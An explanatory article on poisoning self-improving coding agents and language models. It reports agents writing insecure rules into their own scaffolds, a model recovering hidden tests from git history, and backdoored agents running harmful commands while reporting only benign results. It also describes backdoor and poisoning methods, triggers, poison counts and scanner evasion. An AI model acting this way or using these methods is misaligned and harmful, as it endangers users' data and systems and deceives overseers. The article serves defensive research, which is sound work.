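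A poisoned benchmark works by getting the agent to overfit to a few unusual tasks. For example, the agent might learn to add an export branch to every handler, which makes it worse at ordinary work. The original instructions obstruct this attack because they discourage changes made for particular tasks, which tends to stop such changes at the diagnosis stage whether or not they involve a security flaw.

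Zhang and colleagues had a related worry when they designed the DGM. The diagnosis prompt for SWE-bench gives the diagnosing model the hidden tests, so an agent could raise its score by building the answers into its scaffold. They inspected the logs and found no sign of this. Their best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the seed agent, which suggests that it had learned skills useful beyond SWE-bench.

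The original DGM's instructions were meant to keep improvements general, and Roesner and Kohno believe that its resistance to poisoning was accidental. This resistance may also be weaker than it looks. They report no counts for their early trials with the original prompt, and they did not run a full comparison in which only the prompt changed. A tool that the original DGM never proposed in a few trials might still appear in a longer series.

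Whether an agent can edit the diagnosis prompt also matters. A DGM agent can't, so a poisoned benchmark can't lead it to remove the instruction to be general. A hyperagent can rewrite the way it plans improvements and might discard such an instruction if doing so raised its score. Nobody has tested this with the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues keep the final test tasks away from their hyperagents, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the tasks it trains on.

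Roesner and Kohno's results therefore don't demonstrate a practical way to spread this backdoor. The researchers changed the DGM's prompt, which an attacker who supplied only a benchmark could not have done, and the attack failed on the two systems whose prompts they left alone. They did succeed within their threat model with the disabled security check on SICA and Hyperagents, so the general method is practical for at least one flaw.

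The altered DGM is still relevant to systems other people might build. The added text reads like ordinary engineering advice, since a developer could reasonably want an agent to save and reuse code it keeps rewriting. A company that gave its own agent similar advice would recreate the conditions of the one successful run without an attacker.

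## Why the backdoor spread less easily than other flaws

Roesner and Kohno got the keyword backdoor into held-out solutions in one of nine poisoned runs. With another flaw, a disabled security check on web connections, they succeeded in seven of eleven poisoned runs, and in those seven every held-out solution contained the flaw.

### The disabled certificate check

When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to its encryption key. The program checks that the name is right and that a trusted organisation has signed the certificate. If a programmer disables these checks, the program still encrypts its traffic but can't verify who is receiving it. Somebody who controls a café's wireless network could then carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by posing as the library's payroll provider, reading the salaries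 that the library's program sends, and altering the replies.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to disable certificate checks. The owner of an internal or test server may sign its certificate themselves instead of getting one from a trusted organisation, and programs normally reject self-signed certificates.

Every test server in the poisoned benchmark used a self-signed certificate, which the task descriptions didn't mention. Ordinary, safe code failed with an error, so an agent could pass only by disabling certificate checks. The tests didn't directly check for insecure code, so a user could mistake the benchmark for a harmless set of exercises in fetching web pages. The only difference in the clean version was that its servers used trusted certificates.

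The ten held-out tasks involved public addresses with valid certificates, so safe code would have worked. The table shows how many of the thirty solutions in each run disabled certificate checks. The DGM is again the version with the altered diagnosis prompt.

| System and model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
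| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | No run reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | No run reported |

By its second generation, SICA with Qwen3.5-397B had written itself an instruction to disable certificate checks. Hyperagents had done so by its third. One of SICA's instructions covered only self-signed certificates, but Qwen3.5-397B then also disabled the checks for a public site with a valid certificate, with the explanation that self-signed certificates required it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote SICA an instruction to allow disabling the checks "when needed", then disabled them in every held-out solution.

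In SICA, a committee of three AI reviewers examines each proposed change. In the Qwen3.5-397B runs, all three supported disabling the checks everywhere and raised objections only about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed more careful wording, but the committee only asked for simpler guidance, and the instruction did not change.

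### Why four poisoned runs failed

In its second run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that disabled the checks by default but never called it. It wrote the held-out solutions itself, and they were safe. It also ignored its tools on the practice tasks, which kept its scores on the poisoned benchmark down to 0.4 and 0.6. It had left its backdoor-writing tool unused too, so its zeros are poor evidence that it recognised either flaw as dangerous.

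Sonnet 4.5 did not build a tool that was unsafe by default. In one run its tool searched for certificates that would let the checks succeed, and in the other the tool could disable the checks only on request. These agents scored 0.2 and 0.4 on the poisoned benchmark, losing marks because their tools were safer.

### When HTTPS is only part of the job

An agent might learn to disable the checks only in exercises that resemble the ones it practised on. Roesner and Kohno therefore wrote five larger tasks that happened to need a web connection: installing a software package, fetching a user's picture, checking for an update, finding a city's coordinates and reporting a measurement. They gave each task to the seven contaminated agents three times in each of two wordings.

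When the description included the words "over HTTPS", 101 of 105 solutions disabled the checks. When only the web address showed that the connection used HTTPS, 92 of 105 did. The whole drop came from the agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, whose count fell from 56 to 47 of 60. Those running on Sonnet 4.5 disabled the checks every time. One Hyperagents agent did so even in a separate task named "secure_fetch". None of the seed agents disabled them in either version of the five tasks.

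### Forged tokens and unsafe configuration files

Two more flaws spread to all three systems, though less completely. In one, the server doesn't check the signature on a JSON Web Token (JWT), a small signed record that it can use to recognise a logged-in user. Anyone can then forge an administrator's token. The poisoned tasks supplied the wrong key for checking signatures, so an agent could read the token's data only by skipping the check. The held-out tasks supplied the right key.

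The other flaw concerns YAML, a format for configuration files. The most permissive way of loading a YAML file in Python lets the file create objects inside the program, so a malicious file can run its own code. A safe loader accepts only plain data, which was enough for the held-out tasks.

| Flaw | DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped JWT signature check | 43 of 48 (90%) | 15 of 48 (31%) | 35 of 48 (73%) |
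| Unsafe YAML loading | 30 of 30 (100%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the seed agents never wrote either flaw on these tasks. The DGM's JWT tool skipped the check for tasks that used words such as "read" but kept it for tasks that used words such as "verify", so the agent had learned a bad conditional rule.

The YAML figures for SICA and Hyperagents overstate the attack's success because both agents chose an intermediate loader, which blocks the simplest way of running an attacker's code but still carries some risk. Roesner and Kohno point out that the certificate check has no intermediate option, which may partly explain why its results were all or nothing.

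The lowest of these rates are below the 40 per cent that the keyword backdoor reached in its one successful run. But the JWT and YAML flaws spread in every reported run, including those on SICA and Hyperagents, where the backdoor never became an instruction.

### The step at which the backdoor fell behind

Roesner and Kohno's early tests of the DGM give the fairest comparison because they used the same models and scaffold for every flaw. The table compares the backdoor's rates for proposing and building a tool with those of the other four flaws.

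| Flaw | Proposed, gpt-oss-120b | Proposed, Qwen3.5-397B | Built, gpt-oss-120b | Built, Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled certificate check | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Keyword backdoor | 7 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Running a user's text as code | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Following a redirect without rechecking the address | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | Not tested | Not tested |
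| Missing permission check on individual records | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Not tested | Not tested |

The backdoor was proposed in the diagnosis almost as often as the disabled certificate check. But when the agent had to write the tool, the certificate flaw survived in 41 of 48 attempts and the backdoor in only 11. A general preference for safe code can't explain this difference, since it should have removed the certificate flaw as well.

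The two benchmarks also differed, so some of the gap may come from the benchmark rather than the flaw. The seed agent wrote the backdoor in every poisoned practice solution, which suggests that these early tests used the Backdoor-Optional version, where the backdoor earned no marks.

### Testing the backdoor against the successful flaws

Roesner and Kohno list five properties of the flaw, the benchmark and the model that helped the certificate attack succeed. They regard these as sufficient but don't claim that any one is necessary. They gave the list to Claude Code, which suggested further flaws to try, including those that led to the JWT and YAML benchmarks. This is some evidence that the list is useful, though they don't report how many suggestions failed.

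The backdoor has at least two of the properties. A model must normally write the safe version, because otherwise the agent has nothing to learn from the poisoned tasks. Neither model wrote the backdoor on clean tasks, but gpt-oss-120b omitted the permission check on individual records in 6 of 10 clean solutions, so an attacker would hardly need to teach it that flaw. Newer agents make similar mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a test in which three coding agents each built two applications, and all three left gaps in access control in both. DryRun Security, which ran the test, makes a code-review tool and so has a commercial interest in such findings. Even so, record-handling code that lacks permission checks may be a more likely source of leaked data than a poisoned benchmark.

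The flaw must also do no visible harm on ordinary tasks. A program that skips the certificate check still fetches the right page from an honest server, and a handler with an export branch still returns the right record to anyone who doesn't send the keyword. Both flaws meet this requirement, so it doesn't explain the backdoor's poor results.

The backdoor reached held-out tasks only after a run in which the tests required it. This gives some support to the idea that, for a flaw to spread, the benchmark should make it necessary for a good score. But four of the five runs with that benchmark failed, so the requirement was not enough. The backdoor, an undocumented way to fetch every record, also looks odd, while a self-signed certificate on a test server has an innocent explanation, though whether this difference affected the models is conjecture.

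Roesner and Kohno also think a flaw spreads more easily if it is familiar code that the model would write unprompted in the right circumstances. Disabling the certificate check takes a few standard lines of Python. In one clean run, where every certificate was valid, Qwen3.5-397B still built a tool with an option to disable the check. No clean run on the backdoor tasks produced a tool with an export branch.

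Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either. Python's built-in command for running text as code is at least as well known, yet the diagnosis almost never proposed a tool that used it unsafely. One proposal from gpt-oss-120b asked for a safe version instead. The tests in that benchmark checked only the answers to sums, so safe code could pass. The certificate, JWT and YAML flaws were familiar and helped the agent pass the tests, while the required version of the backdoor helped it pass but was unfamiliar. This pattern suggests that an attack works best when the flaw is familiar and helps the agent pass, but the benchmarks differed in too many other ways to prove it.

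The backdoor seems to have failed most clearly on the last property, that the tasks encourage the agent to apply the flaw too widely. Roesner and Kohno found that the models tended to treat the backdoor as a "local, source-specific convention". In three of the DGM's four poisoned backdoor runs with Qwen3.5-397B, the resulting tool copied the export branch only if the project or its tests already contained it. With certificates, the same model applied a special-case instruction everywhere.

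The tools and instructions show this difference, but its cause is conjecture. One reason may be that an agent writing a web fetcher can't know which certificate a server will present, and code without the certificate check works with any of them. An agent writing a record handler can see whether the project uses an export mode, and if it doesn't, the agent gains nothing by adding one.

Agents that nobody has attacked also show both kinds of behaviour. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned from failed attempts at simulated household, shopping and customer-service tasks. Many lessons stayed tied to the task that produced them. In four of five set-ups, even agents given only verified lessons did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. Other lessons lost their conditions. For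 example, "go back before a new search" became a rule always to go back from a results page. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 to 26 per cent of the updates the researchers reviewed contained this kind of distortion. Those agents learned without scores or test results, so the parallel with Roesner and Kohno's systems is loose.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Roesner and Kohno acknowledge that they varied model and scaffold together and did not fully investigate the effect of each, but some of their runs allow partial comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 kept the certificate check in the DGM and disabled it in SICA and Hyperagents, so the scaffold mattered. Within the DGM, Qwen3.5-397B always disabled the check on held-out tasks and the other two models never did, so the model mattered too.

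The results also depended on the flaw or its benchmark. With Qwen3.5-397B in the DGM, the certificate benchmark succeeded completely in both runs, while the benchmark that required the backdoor succeeded only partly, and in only one of two runs. The effect of each property alone remains untested. Isolating familiarity, for example, would require two benchmarks that reward insecure code equally and differ only in how common that code is.

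### Whether stronger models resist

Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model in the reported runs, but its record was mixed. Roesner and Kohno suggest that a model's tendency to optimize for a high score can outweigh its general tendency to write secure code. Their results are consistent with this idea, but they ran no experiment that separates the two tendencies.

Greater ability can also help the attacker. Roesner and Kohno saw only Sonnet 4.5 recover the hidden tests and reference solutions left in a project's git history. On a poisoned benchmark, the reference solution contains the flaw, so finding that solution made the model more exposed to the attack. Roesner and Kohno removed the history before the reported Hyperagents and DGM runs, so the leak doesn't explain those results. They also reported the leak to the Hyperagents developers, who confirmed the problem and the fix.

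Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published a replication with these or any other models. The nearest evidence comes from different experiments. For example, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that agents on all six models they tested could copy malicious code from a shared library into their own tools.

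A stronger model may also learn more general lessons. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents corrections from which they had to infer a hidden rule. For example, the rule might exclude the founding members of the Star Alliance, while an agent learns only that flights by Lufthansa and Thai Airways don't count but flights by ITA Airways do. Agents using GPT-6-Luna mostly listed the corrected cases as exceptions. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the six learning methods often identified the group, and they solved about 60 per cent of the tests with unfamiliar members, up from 8 per cent.

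This ability could help or hinder an attacker. A stronger model might generalize from a few poisoned tasks and add an export mode to every record handler. It might also limit the exception to certificate checks to servers with self-signed certificates.

Recent models do copy flaws from surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked five agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to fill in missing parts of real C and C++ programs. Each program also contained code that did a similar job, which was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower in the insecure version, depending on the agent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 per cent.

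When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70 per cent of the time, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In a separate set of web-service tasks, the agents copied flaws mainly when they were relevant to the new task.

These agents did not modify themselves, and the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, not backdoors. But the findings suggest that an agent may copy a backdoor already in a project. If one record handler has an export branch, the agent may treat the branch as a local convention and add it to the next handler. Roesner and Kohno's held-out tasks could not reveal this risk because their starting code contained no backdoor.

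## Poisoned training data and the model's own weights

Roesner and Kohno's agents stored everything they learned in their scaffolds, and the models' weights stayed the same. But developers also train models on tasks and recorded solutions. Training on poisoned tasks changes the weights, and every agent that uses the model then has that change, even if its scaffold is clean.

Paying people to demonstrate tasks is expensive, so developers increasingly record a powerful "teacher" model doing the tasks and train a cheaper model on the recordings, as Boisvert, Puri and colleagues explain in *Malice in Agentland* (2025).

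### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a task with a finished solution and adjusts the weights to make that solution more likely. The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

```
loss = -( log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ... + log p(last token) )
```

Here, p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of the recorded solution. Suppose the solution is a record handler with the clinic's export branch. The model gives most of the ordinary code a high probability, and a token with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss. The branch is much less likely under the model, and if its first token had a probability of 0.001, that token alone would add about 6.9. Training therefore works most strongly to raise the probability of the part of the solution that the model wouldn't have written.

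The formula doesn't measure whether the code is safe. Developers often keep only recordings in which the solution passed its tests, but ordinary tests wouldn't detect the branch, because the handler still answers ordinary requests correctly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded solution. The model attempts the task several times, the tests score each attempt, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. A widely used version calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

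```
advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose the hidden tests require the export branch and the model makes eight attempts. Two include the branch and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the attempts with the branch and about -0.58 for the others, and training makes the branch more likely. If none of the eight attempts includes the branch, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

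Imitation learning uses a poisoned task's recorded solution, while reinforcement learning uses its tests. This difference matters for Roesner and Kohno's Backdoor-Optional benchmark, which failed when agents could change only their scaffolds. Fine-tuning a model on the benchmark's reference solutions, which contain the backdoor, would directly train it to write the backdoor. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks wouldn't favour the backdoor, because handlers with and without it earn the same reward.

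With Backdoor-Required, reinforcement learning would reward the backdoor only if the model sometimes wrote it. These predictions follow from how the two methods work. Roesner and Kohno didn't test them because they trained no models.

### Early attacks on code completion

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on tools that suggest code as a programmer types. These tools learn from public code, so an attacker can poison one by getting a few files into the projects its developer collects. Developers usually collect popular projects. The researchers found that 600 stars, which users give to endorse projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, could put a project among the top 5,000 Python projects, and some websites claim to sell stars.

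The poisoned files taught a tool to suggest an insecure option wherever programmers choose a security setting. One such option was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals when two blocks of data are identical. One attack raised the probability that the tool would suggest ECB first from 0 to 100 per cent in all projects. A targeted attack raised it from 0 to 73 per cent in one chosen project, and the tool almost never suggested ECB first elsewhere. Both figures appear to come from a stronger form of attack, in which the attacker trains the model directly instead of planting files.

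Later attacks made the poisoned files harder to recognise. Aghakhani and colleagues (2023) showed in *TrojanPuzzle* that a model could learn to suggest malicious code that never appeared whole in its training data. Yan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in their CodeBreaker attack to rewrite vulnerable code so that automatic security checks no longer flagged it.

In all three cases, the model learned to suggest vulnerable code. A weak encryption setting endangers everyone who uses the finished program, even if no one enters a keyword.

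### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The best-known model backdoor that produces insecure code comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training seemed to teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

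Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They controlled the whole training process, so their experiment provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could insert one.

Other researchers have since used similar models to test defences. One of the test models in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) writes secure code for the year 2024 and insecure code for 2025. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues gave a coding model the trigger "Current year: 2024" and then asked it to name its trigger. Its guesses had no overlap with the true trigger, and extra training on reversed examples, which lead from the bad behaviour back to the prompt, hardly helped.

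Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for guessing triggers that made it misbehave when added to a prompt. After a short period of training, models suddenly began to name their triggers accurately. The researchers used the recovered triggers to train the bad behaviour away. This reduced the attack success rate (the share of triggered cases in which a model backdoor produces its payload) by an average of 73 per cent across five types of backdoor.

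This defence assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. The library's developers would have to suspect that their model writes hidden branches before they could reward guesses at the trigger that make it write one.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Hubinger and colleagues could use any number of examples, but an outside attacker has to insert them into somebody else's training data. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so this assumption made them look harder to poison.

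Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption on pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared in its input, then produce gibberish.

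The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that data, the share used in earlier studies, would have taken 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many.

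The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Learning to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is much simpler than learning to write a working backdoor into a program. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for "backdooring code", which earlier work had found harder than producing gibberish. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many poisoned record handlers would teach a model to write the export branch. Still, the study makes it risky to assume that a few bad examples will be harmless in a large clean dataset.

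Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen document into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

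### Agents that leak their users' data

An agent can do more damage than a model that only writes text, because its scaffold acts on the model's output. Boisvert and colleagues trained customer-service and web-browsing agents on recordings that contained a few poisoned steps. In each poisoned step, the agent read something containing a trigger and responded by sending confidential information to an attacker's server. They report that the attack succeeded in over 80 per cent of triggered tasks.

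The customer-service agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4,000 clean samples. Adding 40 poisoned samples had no effect, and adding 80 caused a leak in only 1 per cent of triggered tasks. With 100, the agent leaked data in 97 per cent. Because the threshold is so sharp, a test with slightly too few poisoned samples can make an attack look impossible. The threshold also depends on the model. After 200 poisoned samples, a version with 3 billion parameters leaked in only 47 per cent of tasks, while versions with 14 and 32 billion leaked in nearly all.

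An attacker may not need access to the recordings. In another experiment, the researchers put malicious instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher model would read. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and training the student on recordings of these mistakes gave it a lasting weakness to the same instructions. Before this training, the instructions made the student leak data in 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. Afterwards, the rates were 100 and 92 per cent.

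The training also made the agents better at ordinary tasks. In the customer-service version of this experiment, their success rate rose from about 23 to 44 per cent, so a developer who checked only task success would have concluded that the poisoned data had helped.

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean samples. The attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent for customer service and at 100 per cent for web tasks. This seems to conflict with the weakening that Souly and colleagues saw, but the experiments differ in training stage, behaviour and amount of poison. Boisvert and colleagues started from models with a poison rate of 25 or 50 per cent, far more than an outsider could usually supply.

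Like the library's directory, these agents leak data, but they do it while they work, over a new connection to the attacker's server, and they don't write a backdoor into any program. Blocking unknown outside addresses would stop the agents' leak but not the directory's.

### Backdoors learned from rewards

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training in which a poisoned benchmark would most naturally be used. In RLVR, an automatic check, such as a set of program tests, decides the reward. The attacker in the study can add tasks to the training set but can't alter the check.

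Researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that a model was unlikely to earn the reward if it refused the request. The models learned to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama3-8B-Instruct trained on programming problems, the attack success rate was 76 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the same model trained on clean problems.

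The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 200 poisoned samples for each:

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on requests similar to the training data | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success on other kinds of harmful task | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Average score on four ordinary benchmarks | 45.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |

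Fine-tuning with only 50 samples did about as well on familiar requests as reinforcement learning with 200. But the behaviour learned through reinforcement learning spread much further, to tasks such as writing harmful code, and the model kept almost all of its ordinary ability. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuned models memorise particular pairs of prompt and answer, while rewards amplify harmful behaviour the model was already capable of.

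If the same held for the keyword backdoor, a benchmark whose tests require it might do more lasting harm through reinforcement learning than through copied solutions. But that goes well beyond this evidence. These models already answered harmful requests occasionally, so the rewards had an existing behavior to amplify, whereas Roesner and Kohno's models never wrote the export branch on clean tasks. The attack also needs a long set of instructions as its trigger, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect, and they have only used it to make models comply with harmful requests.

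### Kerkoporta

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) considers a stronger attacker, who carries out the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the finished model for others to download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, warns that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The two publications share some contributors.

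In the experiments, the trigger was a keyword in something the agent read while working. For example, if a user asks the agent to list the unfinished notes in a project and one of the project's files contains the keyword, the agent runs a harmful command alongside the search and mentions only the notes in its final answer. The researchers tested three commands: one deleted the project, one sent the attacker a record of the user's later commands, and one opened the computer to remote control.

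The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on recordings of solved programming tasks. The attack worked in 33 to 63 per cent of trials on unfamiliar projects with one poisoned recording for every four clean ones, and in 84 to 95 per cent with one for every two. The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. This restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor intact. On unfamiliar projects, the attack's success rate with the smaller model rose slightly, from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent.

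The false-trigger rate, the share of trials in which a model ran the harmful command without the keyword, was zero in 11 of the 12 main conditions. In the other, it averaged 5 per cent, and all the false triggers came from one of the five test projects. A developer who tested such a model on ordinary work would probably see nothing wrong.

Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned recordings that reasoning acknowledged the trigger. The researchers repeated one of the attacks without those passages:

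| Model | Tasks tested | With reasoning about the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Similar to the training tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Unfamiliar projects | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar to the training tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unfamiliar projects | 84.1% | 0.0% |

On unfamiliar projects, the attack nearly vanished. This helps defenders, because anyone who reads the reasoning of a model with the working backdoor may see the trigger mentioned. But the larger model still ran the command in most familiar tasks without any such reasoning. Syros and colleagues, who tested no model above 9 billion parameters, suggest that even larger models may be able to do so more generally.

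The backdoor also still worked when the scaffold changed. The researchers had made the recordings with Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of trials for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger. In Pi, an open-source scaffold, the rates were 74 and 77 per cent. In Codex, which has a different format for running commands, they fell to 37 and 63 per cent. Replacing the scaffold removes an insecure instruction that a self-modifying agent has written into it, but would not have made these models safe.

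### What the models learned to do

These attacks harm different people at different moments. Only some of them leave anything behind in the software that the model helps to write.

| Work | What the model does when triggered | What ends up in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Suggests a weak security setting | A vulnerability |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Writes code with an exploitable flaw | A vulnerability |
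| Souly and colleagues | Produces gibberish, switches language or answers harmful requests | No backdoor |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Sends a user's data to an attacker | No backdoor |
| Guo and colleagues | Complies with harmful requests | No backdoor, unless the request is for one |
| Syros and colleagues | Runs a harmful command on the developer's computer | No backdoor, unless an intruder adds one later |

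None of these researchers trained a model to write a hidden branch that returns sensitive data in response to a keyword. No well-known study of poisoned code models appears to have done so either, though a less prominent one may have. It is therefore an open question how many training examples this would take and how often the trained model would write the branch.

Fine-tuning a model to write the backdoor may be easier than changing a scaffold. The attack on the DGM depended on the models proposing and building a tool that wrote the backdoor, which they usually failed to do in Roesner and Kohno's early tests. Fine-tuning doesn't require the model to plan anything, because training changes the weights directly. The backdoor branch is also one short pattern, whereas the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to produce several kinds of flaw.

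On the other hand, the model still has to apply the lesson to new programs, and the branch has to use each program's own names for the request and the stored data. A model trained on handlers whose tasks all mention an export mode might learn to write one only when a task mentions it. Qwen3.5-397B usually drew a similar lesson in the DGM, and imitation wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

### Effects beyond the code

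Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. When they asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. Some said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

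The code alone didn't cause the change. In a control experiment, a model didn't become hostile after training on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. A record handler with a concealed export branch resembles the deceptive examples, while one written for a task that openly asks for an export mode is closer to the control, but nobody appears to have tested either.

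A side effect like this could alert a developer to poisoned data, because people would notice a coding assistant making threats well before they found a two-line branch in its code. But it is not a dependable warning, since the effect was weaker in some of the other models that Betley and colleagues tested. They also trained a model that wrote insecure code and gave hostile answers only when a trigger was present, so a developer who questioned it without the trigger would have seen nothing unusual.

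## Protecting benchmarks, agents and the data itself

A poisoned benchmark is easiest to stop before an agent trains on it, because further training on clean tasks may not remove a flaw the agent has already learned.

### Checking a benchmark before use

A team can detect an altered copy of a known benchmark by comparing the cryptographic hash of its files with the hash the original publisher gives. A match only shows that the files are the publisher's, so it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

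The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends checking that third-party components come from trusted sources and keeping a register of them. The guidance is mainly about tools and other agents, but a benchmark that influences how an agent rewrites itself should be checked and registered in the same way.

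Somebody also has to read the reference solutions and hidden tests, and find out whether secure code can pass. Three of the benchmarks that Roesner and Kohno built show why one check is not enough:

| Poisoned benchmark | Reference solutions | Hidden tests | Can secure code pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor-Optional | Contain the export branch | Never use the branch | Yes |
| Backdoor-Required | Contain the export branch | Demand the branch | No |
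| Disabled certificate check | Disable the check | Only check that the fetch worked | No |

Secure code gets a full score on Backdoor-Optional, so only someone who reads the reference solutions would notice the problem. This matters most if the team plans to fine-tune a model on them. The certificate tests look harmless when read, and the quickest way to expose them is to run a secure solution against them and see it fail.

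Writing a secure solution for every task takes time. An unmodified agent that normally writes secure code can do much of this work, and the team can then investigate the tasks it fails. Most failures will have ordinary causes, but an error about an untrusted certificate is a reason to inspect the server.

### Why a legitimate-looking task can fail the check

Any one of the certificate tasks could come from a real job, but the descriptions don't tell the agent that it is dealing with an exception, and nowhere in the set does it practise on a server where the certificate check succeeds. An auditor who reads only the descriptions and the tests would miss both problems, so the audit has to include the test environment, with its certificates, keys and configuration files.

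A team that wants to keep such a task can give the agent the server's certificate and tell it to trust that certificate, so that secure code can pass. The team can also add tasks with ordinary certificates. These changes remove the pressure to disable certificate checks everywhere, though nobody appears to have measured how well they work.

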